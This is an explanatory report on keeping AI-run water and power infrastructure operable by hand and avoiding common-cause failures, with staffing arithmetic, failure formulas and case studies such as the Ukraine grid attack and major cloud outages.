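| Conventional automation | Float switches, timers and fixed set points | An engineer who can adjust the controllers | Spare controllers with the right settings | Set points for each season |
| Remote control by people | Operators who send each command from the control room | Enough operators for every shift | Spare communication devices | Live readings, a current network diagram |
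| Local control on site | Crews who work the switches and valves | Field crews day and night | Vehicles, fuel, keys, hand tools | Maps of sites and valves, gauges that work without the network |
| Paper with telephone or radio | The same crews, directed by voice | A coordinator as well as the crews | Charged radios, paper forms | Printed maps, phone numbers and lists of critical customers |

If the AI scheduler for a pump that fills a hilltop tank fails, a float switch can keep the tank full, though the pump may run when electricity is expensive. If the float switch fails too, an operator can start the pump from the control room. If the link to the pump station is down, someone has to drive there and turn a switch from automatic to manual. If the control room has also lost its computers, that person reads the tank gauge and radios the level to a coordinator, who writes it down with the time.

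Small gaps in preparation can prevent manual operation. An electronic lock may depend on the network that has just failed, or a printed map may leave out a valve added last year. Radios need their own backup power, since voice links failed during the Iberian grid restart.

A utility that switches off a model for crossing preset performance thresholds normally returns to conventional automation, but an attack can force it straight to local control. In *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the US agency CISA advises companies to plan as if the control system were actively working against safe operation. The screen might then show a nearly empty tank as full, so staff need a gauge they can read on site.

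### How many people local control takes

Suppose a water company has 60 pumping stations, and during a failure someone must visit each one twice a day. If a visit takes an hour including travel, the company needs 120 staff-hours a day, or 15 people on eight-hour shifts. In general, for $n$ stations with $v$ visits a day of $h$ hours each and shifts of $s$ hours, the number of people on duty is:

$$N = \frac{n\,v\,h}{s}$$

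Fifteen people can do this for one day. To do it every day, the company needs 21 people if each works five days out of seven, and 24 if a tenth of its staff are also on holiday or ill at any time.

Two visits a day may also be too few. If a tank falls to its minimum level in six hours with the pump off, 12 hours between visits could leave customers without water.

| Situation | Staff-hours a day | People on duty |
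|---|---|---|
| Two visits to every station | 120 | 15 |
| Four visits to the 20 stations with small tanks, two to the rest | 160 | 20 |
| Two visits to every station, but flooded roads make each one take 90 minutes | 180 | 23 |

Adopting AI can end a company's ability to operate manually without anyone deciding to give it up. Suppose a company with 60 stations installs software to monitor and run them, and cuts its field crews from 15 people a day to five. If the software fails, five people can visit only 40 stations in a day, leaving 20 unvisited. The company sees the saved salaries in its accounts every year, but it may not need the missing crews for a decade. The people who leave also take knowledge that isn't on any map, such as which valve sticks in cold weather.

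The company can keep the crews and give them other work at the stations, such as inspections and repairs. This makes the software less profitable, but cutting the crews saves less than it appears to if the company still needs them in an emergency. Borrowing staff or hiring contractors is cheaper but less reliable. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), guidance written with international partners, warns that operators will compete for vendors, fuel and chemicals in a crisis.

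### Ukraine, Norsk Hydro and Aliquippa

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over operators' workstations at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers and disabled the devices that carried commands to substations, so the control rooms could not simply close the breakers again, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). That analysis lists at least 27 disconnected substations, which it considers probably an undercount. CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from a US programme on control-system security, gives more than 50.

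Staff restored power within one to six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, according to the teaching notes *Ukraine Power Grid* (OT Security Notes, 2026). The computers took months to recover. All three companies were still operating under constraints two months after the attack, when CISA published its account based on interviews with their staff. Neither CISA nor SANS and E-ISAC gave a figure for the cost.

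The companies' automation made the attack possible because it let one workstation open breakers at many sites. The companies recovered quickly because crews could reach those sites and the breakers still worked by hand. A company that has since cut its crews would probably take longer to recover, even if every breaker still had a manual control.

An attack on 19 March 2019 encrypted computers and servers across the worldwide business of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, and some parts of the company coped better than others. That day, Hydro (2019) reported that its remelting plants were running normally with a lot of manual work, while several other plants had stopped temporarily because they could not connect to their production systems. On 26 March, Hydro reported that energy, alumina and primary metal production was running as normal, but three of the units that press aluminium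 into shaped parts were at 70 to 80 percent of their usual output, and the unit that makes building systems was almost at a standstill.

The first full week cost 300 to 350 million kroner, mostly in lost sales and margins. Hydro's later summary of the attack puts the total at around 800 million kroner, or about 90 million dollars at the time. Hydro's *Fourth quarter 2019* gives a lower estimate of 650 to 750 million kroner for that year and records 187 million in insurance payments. The difference between the units probably came from information as much as from machinery. A furnace that makes the same metal every day needs few instructions, but workers at a plant that makes parts to order need each customer's specifications. If an AI system generated new settings for each order, last month's printouts would be less useful.

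The attack on Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023 was much smaller. Hackers disabled a controller at a station that boosts water pressure for two townships. The station sent an alarm and staff took manual control, the water authority's chairman said in John Paul's *Iranian-Linked Cyber Army Had Partial Control Of Aliquippa Water System* (2023). Four days later, staff were still running the station by hand, and the authority planned to replace the controller. In *Federal officials investigating after pro-Iran group allegedly hacked water authority in Pennsylvania*, Lyngaas and Sgueglia report the general manager's complaint that somebody had to get up at three in the morning to switch pumps.

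He also said that service was never disrupted, but Paul's *Cyber Attack On Aliquippa Water Caused $20,000 In Damage* reports that pressure in the townships was briefly affected. The damage came to more than $20,000. Staff had only one station to look after, and they still did most of the water treatment by hand because the plant dated from the 1930s. The chairman cited this manual treatment as a reason such an attack could not affect water quality. The authority was already building a modern replacement, where the same staff might have a harder job.

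Hackers who attacked other small US water utilities between 2022 and April 2024 pushed settings to their maximum, turned off alarms and locked operators out. Some tanks overflowed slightly, but most of the utilities switched to manual control and quickly restored operations, according to a CISA fact sheet reproduced in Sun Times News' *Defending Operational Technology (OT) Operations against ongoing pro-Russia hacktavist activity*.

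These cases are good evidence that manual fallback can work. But the staff took over from conventional automation, so we can infer little from these cases about a plant where AI has made the decisions for years.

### How skills fade

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but still expect a person to take over when the automation fails. That person has had little recent practice and must handle an unusual situation, which requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge also noted that the first operators of an automated plant often rely on what they learned when they ran it by hand. Their successors never had that experience, so a fallback that works in the first few years may fail later. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they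 rarely intervene.

The best-known recent evidence on AI and loss of skill comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

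The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI regularly, so something else may have caused the fall. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI, and busier doctors may search less carefully. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in about 25 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it in the first period, which suggests that the patients or the workload changed as well as the doctors' skills.

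The result applies best to similar work, such as looking for cracks in photographs of power lines. It applies less well to control rooms, where operators have alarms, written procedures and colleagues to help them. But the doctors kept doing colonoscopies throughout, while an operator whose pumps run automatically may not start one by hand for a year. The loss could therefore be smaller in a control room or much larger.

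Direct evidence of skill loss in control rooms is scarce. In the simulated chemical plant described earlier, the researchers never took the AI assistant away to see how people managed without it. Fallon describes simulator training for operators from four US utilities, in which a trainer asked what had changed, what it meant and what would happen next, and rated the answers from 1 to 5. The training did not measure skill loss, but a utility could do so by asking its operators the same questions before it installs AI and every year afterwards with the AI switched off.

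### Drills, AI-free shifts and simulators

A drill tests whether the organisation can switch to manual operation at all. Staff find out whether the keys fit, the radios reach every valley and enough people answer their phones at night. The Australian guidance recommends disconnecting all vital systems in tests, because testing one system alone may miss what it depends on. For example, a pump station tested alone might pass only because a login server on the office network is still running. But a utility may hold such a drill only once a year, which is too seldom to keep skills fresh.

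Regular shifts without AI give operators more practice on the real equipment. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. If a waterworks has five crews and runs one shift a week without AI, each crew practises every five weeks. If the software saves 100,000 euros a year, going without it one day in 14 costs about 7,000 euros a year. These shifts mostly teach normal operation, though, because nobody should cause a dangerous fault on a working plant for practice.

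Simulators can show operators those faults safely and repeatedly. But they can include only the faults that someone thought of and modelled correctly, and a simulator in a training room does not test the keys or the roads. A utility with enough money should use all three methods. A small one would probably gain most from an annual drill and shifts without AI, which need no new equipment.

### Rules on operating while disconnected

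US pipeline regulations contain one of the clearer legal duties to prepare for manual operation. Controllers of hazardous-liquid and gas pipelines watch pressures, flows and valves from a control room, and either operate the equipment remotely or send people to do it, as the Federal Register's *Pipeline Safety* (2009) explains. Operators of hazardous-liquid pipelines must test their internal communication plan for safe manual operation at least once each calendar year, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. This makes companies check that the control room can reach field staff. The test is much narrower than running the pipeline by hand for a day, and the rule does not cover water or electricity.

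Recent guidance recommends more but is not binding. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) recommends that operators be able to disconnect vital systems from the internet and all other networks for three months while maintaining critical services. Staff would probably have to do by hand any automated work that normally relies on those connections. The agency also wants operators to keep tested offline backups and to store spare equipment within quick reach. The 2026 guidance adds keeping paper copies of the plan and disconnecting in stages, beginning with remote workers' access and ending with complete isolation.

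In the United States, CISA has launched an initiative also called CI Fortify. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, calls it a sign of "an emerging expectation" that operators can keep essential services going while disconnected.

If a utility isolated its control network for three months, a pump scheduler in a vendor's cloud would stop working on the first day. A scheduler inside the control network could keep running, but it would have no outside weather forecasts or electricity prices unless the utility arranged a one-way feed. For the company with 60 stations, three months of local control would take almost 11,000 staff-hours, so it would need to keep conventional automation working during the isolation and save its crews for stations where the automation fails.

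### When a system cannot run by hand at full output

Some modern systems are too fast or complicated for people to run at full output. At Hwaseong, no crew could keep up with the software's constant adjustments for three months. People can't manually operate a protective relay on a power line at any output, so its backup has to be another automatic device.

This is a good objection to requiring utilities to provide full service by hand, but they can plan for reduced service instead. The Australian guidance advises operators to identify critical customers in advance, such as other essential services, and set a target for supplying them, for example in megawatts or millions of gallons a day. The 2025 version accepts that other services may suffer in the short term.

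Suppose a waterworks normally treats 1,000 cubic metres an hour, and its staff can safely treat 750 with hourly tests and manual dosing. The lower flow leaves more room for error. Water spends an average of four hours instead of three in a settling basin of 3,000 cubic metres, so more particles settle, and an hour of wrong dosing affects less water. If customers keep using 1,000 cubic metres an hour, the storage tanks lose 250 cubic metres an hour. If the tanks hold 3,000 cubic metres above their minimum level, the company has 12 hours to cut demand by a quarter.

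The company could ban garden watering and ask factories to make the reductions they agreed to beforehand. Officials should settle the order of these restrictions before an emergency, because it affects how the burden is shared. The company also needs to test the 750 figure on a working day. If its staff manage only 400, the 12 hours shrink to five and the planned restrictions will be too small.

A utility is best able to demand a plan for manual operation before it buys the software. Aqrawi-Whitcomb (2026), in *Managing the AI Future*, recommends that contracts for public services specify who can override the system and how it should operate when data, connections or staff fall short. If a works cannot supply its critical customers without the AI, the utility should fix that before it hands over control.

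## Preventing one system from controlling many services

A utility that has to run by hand may need to borrow crews and spare parts. If many services fail on the same day, there isn't enough help for all of them, however well each utility has prepared. Software makes simultaneous failures more likely when one system controls several services, when many operators depend on the same supplier, or when separate systems react to one another.

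### How services become linked without a plan

A city might buy a program to schedule its water pumps, then connect its traffic signals and district heating because it already has the licence and trained staff. Each step saves money, and after ten years one controller runs three services without anyone having proposed it. The program's authority can also grow gradually. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, an opinion article by security analyst Anna Corsaro, argues that organisations rarely document it when an advisory tool in effect starts making the decisions.

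Many operators can also end up with the same AI model or cloud provider because each picks the best product on the market. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes Kleinberg and Raghavan's result that a shared scoring rule can look best to every organisation that adopts it and still leave society worse off than less precise but independent judgements would, because the failures coincide. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, a paper from the British technology trade association techUK, reports that most operators of essential services in the UK buy AI rather than build it, which makes purchasing decisions very important here.

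Some operators don't know whether their AI can send data or commands to their control systems. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports on a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Of the AI deployments in operation, 26 percent can send data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents were unsure about another 26 percent. A typical setup involves an AI company, a cloud host and an equipment vendor, and none of them documents whether the combined system can send commands.

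Separate systems can also cause trouble together even if they share no controller or supplier. The 100-kilowatt pump in an earlier example waits for the electricity price to drop at midnight. If 2,000 such pumps follow the same price, they add 200 MW to the grid at once, even though each scheduling program works correctly. If this demand raises the midnight price the next day, the pumps may all move to one o'clock. RAND's simulations showed a related problem, in which a grid performed worse as more of its operators used AI.

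### The common-cause formula

Suppose each of $n$ systems fails in a given month with probability $q$. A share $\beta$ of those failures has a common cause that stops all the systems, and the rest are independent. The probability that all $n$ fail is then approximately:

$$P \approx \beta q + \bigl((1-\beta)\,q\bigr)^n$$

If three systems each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month, and one failure in ten has a common cause that disables all three, the chance of a joint failure from that cause is 0.001. The chance that all three fail independently is less than one in a million, so the total is still about 0.001, or once in 1,000 months. If all failures were independent, a joint failure would happen once in a million months. A common cause behind a tenth of failures therefore makes a joint failure about a thousand times more likely.

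| Number of systems | No common causes | 1% of failures | 10% of failures | 50% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 925 | 1 in 200 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |

When a tenth of failures have a common cause, going from two systems to five barely reduces the chance that all of them fail together. Finding and removing common causes reduces it much more. With three systems, cutting the share of failures that have a common cause from 10 percent to 1 percent makes a joint failure about a tenth as likely.

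Common causes make systems fail at the same time, but they do not change how often the average system fails. Three utilities that each lose their software in 1 percent of months have the same number of failures over a century whether or not the failures happen together. When they do happen together, each utility needs its own crews and cannot lend them to the others.

The formula has two weaknesses. Engineers estimate $\beta$ from past failures, but they have few records of joint failures in software. The formula also leaves out cascades, in which one failure causes the next. Rausand's *Risk Assessment* classes a cascade as an intrinsic dependency, meaning that the state of one component affects another. The midnight pumps depend on each other in this way, because each one changes the grid that the others use.

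### CrowdStrike and Microsoft 365

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. According to Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (2026), the update needed 21 inputs but the installed software supplied only 20, and computers crashed when they tried to read the missing one. Griffin's *Microsoft outage* reports that more than 8 million computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 90 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Airlines, hospitals and banks that had each bought the product separately to reduce their own risk all failed at the same time.

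The failure of Microsoft 365 in November 2026 combined a common cause with a cascade. Email and the services that depend on it were down worldwide for 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) blames a hidden defect in gateway servers, the computers that connect users to its services. Mynavi News' *Microsoft 365障害、ゲートウェイの80%以上が応答不能に 世界規模に拡大した原因とは* (2026) and El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) add details of what happened:

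1. In July, Microsoft began installing a change that contained the defect, and over several weeks it reached gateways worldwide. Load tests had missed the problem because they used older computers with fewer processor cores.
2. On 12 November, about 14 percent of gateway capacity was out of service. Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, moved to the gateways that also handled email.
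3. North American traffic reached its daily peak, and overloaded servers stopped responding.
4. Software automatically moved their traffic to healthy servers, which had the same defect and failed too. Barriers that should have kept the problem within one region did not work.
5. Engineers restarted servers, but all the waiting connections returned at once and the servers failed again.

Moving traffic away from a broken server normally helps, but it made this failure worse because the other servers had the same defect. A grid company could make the same mistake if one control room lost its AI and passed its work to a second control room with the same software.

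Services that had an alternative did much better. Microsoft switched Teams to another gateway, so chat and meetings worked for most of the outage, but it could not do the same for email. Whittaker reports in *Microsoft outage sparks chaos across NHS, police and schools* that British police forces could not receive crime reports through their websites and asked people to phone. A hospital group in Leeds said its clinical systems were unaffected and appointments were going ahead. International Business Times reported that hospitals elsewhere in the health service cancelled some operations and staff went back to paper records.

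AI caused neither failure, but an AI scheduler in the cloud depends on similar servers and updates. Large cloud failures are fairly common. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites a company's count of 18 major outages at four providers between January and 10 November 2026. In May, voltage fluctuations from lightning disrupted the cooling at Microsoft data centres in the western United States, and the outage lasted 22 hours. A power company that kept its storm-recovery software in such a data centre could lose access to it during a storm.

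### The case for planning services together

Keeping services apart has risks too. Power stations need gas and cooling water, pumps need electricity, and repair crews need open roads and fuel. Suppose a power company schedules work on a Tuesday that will leave a waterworks with one power line instead of two, and the waterworks plans to service its backup generator the same day. Each plan is safe by itself, but together they would allow a single fault to stop the water supply. A program that had both schedules would detect the conflict.

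Planning services together can also produce savings that would not be possible with separate plans. A joint plan could run the 2,000 pumps when the wind is strong and stagger their starting times. And in Texas, power cuts hit gas sites that supplied power stations, partly because the grid operator did not know which sites were critical.

All three problems come mainly from missing information, and companies can share information without giving anyone control over their equipment. Cases are harder when the companies know about a conflict and neither wants to give way. If postponing the generator service costs the waterworks 10,000 euros and postponing the line work costs the power company 12,000, someone has to decide which company postpones its work and who pays. A central program could decide this immediately, but there are usually days or weeks to settle it through a regulator or a contract.

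### The case against a central controller

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that central planners cannot collect the knowledge they need, because it is scattered among many people who each know their own circumstances. Prices let these people coordinate without anyone knowing everything. Much knowledge about infrastructure is also local, such as which valve sticks in cold weather or which village clinics are often closed.

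AI weakens Hayek's argument to some extent, since sensors can report thousands of readings a minute and a language model can read a mechanic's notes. But AI still cannot use what nobody has measured or written down. The argument also fits infrastructure less well than a whole economy, because a power grid already has a central operator and prices cannot organise repairs in the first hour after a storm.

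Concentrated power is a more serious objection. A government that controlled electricity, water and transport through one system could cut off a district that opposed it. A private owner could raise its fees because the city would have no other way to run its services. An attacker would need to break into only one system, and even a mistake would spread further. According to MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*, the transportation secretary told a Senate hearing that the United States stopped flights nationwide in November 2026 because of one misconfigured router.

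*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of society without a sudden AI takeover. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of this work, that need shrinks, and competition makes it hard for any one organisation to hold back. A government that depends on thousands of grid and water workers has to listen when they object, but it can ignore objections more easily if it needs only a few people to maintain the software. The argument is theoretical, and nobody has measured the effect in infrastructure. If it is right, dividing control among several companies would not be enough to prevent this, because each company could still replace its workers.

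In the early 1970s, Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile hired the British management theorist Stafford Beer to design Cybersyn, a system for coordinating state-run industry nationwide. Factories sent production figures to Santiago by telex, a network for typed messages, and a computer program flagged unusual changes. A factory had some time to solve a problem itself before the alert went to more senior officials. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to find out what was in short supply and direct the trucks they still had.

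The military coup of 1973 ended Cybersyn before it was complete, so the system's effect on the economy is unknown. During a strike by the government's opponents, the most helpful part was a network for exchanging messages quickly, which does not need a central program to issue commands. But the network helped the government withstand the strike, so Cybersyn also supports the worry about concentrated power.

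### Sharing plans without sharing commands

Operators can coordinate by exchanging forecasts of what they expect to do and commitments to what they will do. In the pump example, each water company would send the grid operator its planned electricity use for the next day. The grid operator would add up the plans, see the 200 MW jump at midnight, and ask for increases of no more than 50 MW every 15 minutes. The companies would then start their pumps in four groups, at midnight, 12:15, 12:30 and 12:45.

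The last group needs enough water for another 45 minutes. A town that uses 180 cubic metres an hour would need an extra 135 cubic metres in its tank. If the tank does not hold that much, the company can refuse and keep its midnight start, and another company can take the later start. The grid operator never gets access to a pump. There needs to be some penalty for breaking commitments, or companies will promise a late start and then take the early one.

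Even a shared forecast can cause many services to fail at once. If every water company plans with the same weather forecast and it misses a heatwave, all their tanks run low on the same evening. Each company should keep checking the forecast against its own readings.

Power and water companies should keep separate control rooms and accounts, so that a password stolen from the power company doesn't work at the waterworks. An operator limits the permissions of its own software, and this applies the same principle to a whole region. A vendor that serves both companies should have a separate account at each.

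A vendor can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing updates in stages. With 200 customers, it could install each new version at ten of them, wait a week and then continue. If CrowdStrike had done this, the crash would have shown up immediately, and on only a small share of the computers. But staging would not have caught Microsoft's defect, which stayed hidden for more than three months after a rollout that already took weeks. Operators therefore also need limits that still work when every part of a system has the same fault, such as a rule that one region may pass only a fixed amount of work to another. Microsoft plans to make its failure zones smaller and to partition its gateway capacity, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

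Joint exercises can test those boundaries. A power company, a waterworks, a phone company and a hospital could practise losing the same cloud provider on the same morning. They may find that their emergency plans rely on one another, or that all four have reserved the same contractor. The exercise should include the restart, because reconnecting every user at once can cause a second failure. Reconnecting them in groups reduces that risk.

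Governments can help by finding out which services rely on the same AI systems, because a single utility cannot see what its neighbours have bought. techUK asks the British government to map where essential services use AI and who is responsible for it.

In *Load-Bearing*, a US paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) recommend that governments and companies make AI in critical infrastructure resilient now, using established practices for managing the risks of new technology. They note that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They expect changes to become difficult and extremely expensive once AI is built into core operations, partly because fewer people will be able to step in. They also warn that AI itself needs electricity, water and telecommunications,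 so a failure in AI can disrupt these services and a failure in these services can disrupt AI.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the US government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, with CISA leading on its cybersecurity, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). The designation could bring more federal help against attacks, but it would do less about ordinary defects. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, attributes the year's major outages mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. The designation would also leave utilities as dependent on a few suppliers as before.

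### What diversity costs

Using several suppliers means more contracts, more training and more software to keep secure. Staff from one town may be unable to help in the next because the screens are different. Some of the systems will also be worse than the best one.

Suppose three towns use the same system, which fails in each town in 1 percent of months, and half of those failures have a common cause that affects all three. The towns then lose the system together about once every 200 months, or 17 years. If each town instead buys a different system that fails in 2 percent of months, and the failures are unrelated, a joint failure becomes extremely rare, but the total number of failures doubles. Using different systems is worthwhile only if losing all three towns at once does more than nine times the harm of losing one. A joint failure of pump scheduling probably isn't that harmful, because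 a float switch can take over. A joint failure of software that operates circuit breakers might be, since the towns could need the same crews to restore power.

### Whether different models fail independently

The calculation for the three towns assumed that different systems fail independently, which is too optimistic. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The models come from three companies, but the correlation between their errors was 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Likely reasons include similar training data, designs and training from human feedback.

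These figures probably overstate the problem for infrastructure. The study measured each error against the same outcome, so a surprising event produces similar errors in any two cautious forecasters. If both give an event a 10 percent chance and it happens, both are wrong by 90 percentage points, even if they have nothing in common. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training. Language models learn from much of the same internet text, while a water company's demand model learns mostly from local data.

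Still, a different brand name is poor evidence that two models will fail independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would explain. It recommends measuring how the models behave rather than counting suppliers.

A utility can use its own records to check whether two demand models tend to fail at the same time. Suppose each model makes a serious error in 5 percent of the hours in a year, or 438 hours. If the errors were independent, they would coincide in about 22 hours. If they coincide in 200, the second model adds little protection, perhaps because both use the same weather forecast. This check cannot show whether the models share a cloud provider or operating system, so the utility has to ask its vendors.

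A backup that fails for different reasons than the main system is often more useful than a more reliable one that shares its causes of failure. Suppose a utility's main scheduler fails 1 percent of the time, and half of those failures would also disable a second copy. With that copy as the backup, both fail together about 0.5 percent of the time. With a simple timer that fails 3 percent of the time, but for unrelated reasons, both fail together only 0.03 percent of the time. The timer is also much cheaper than a second AI supplier. However, the scheduler and the timer still depend on the same pump and power supply.
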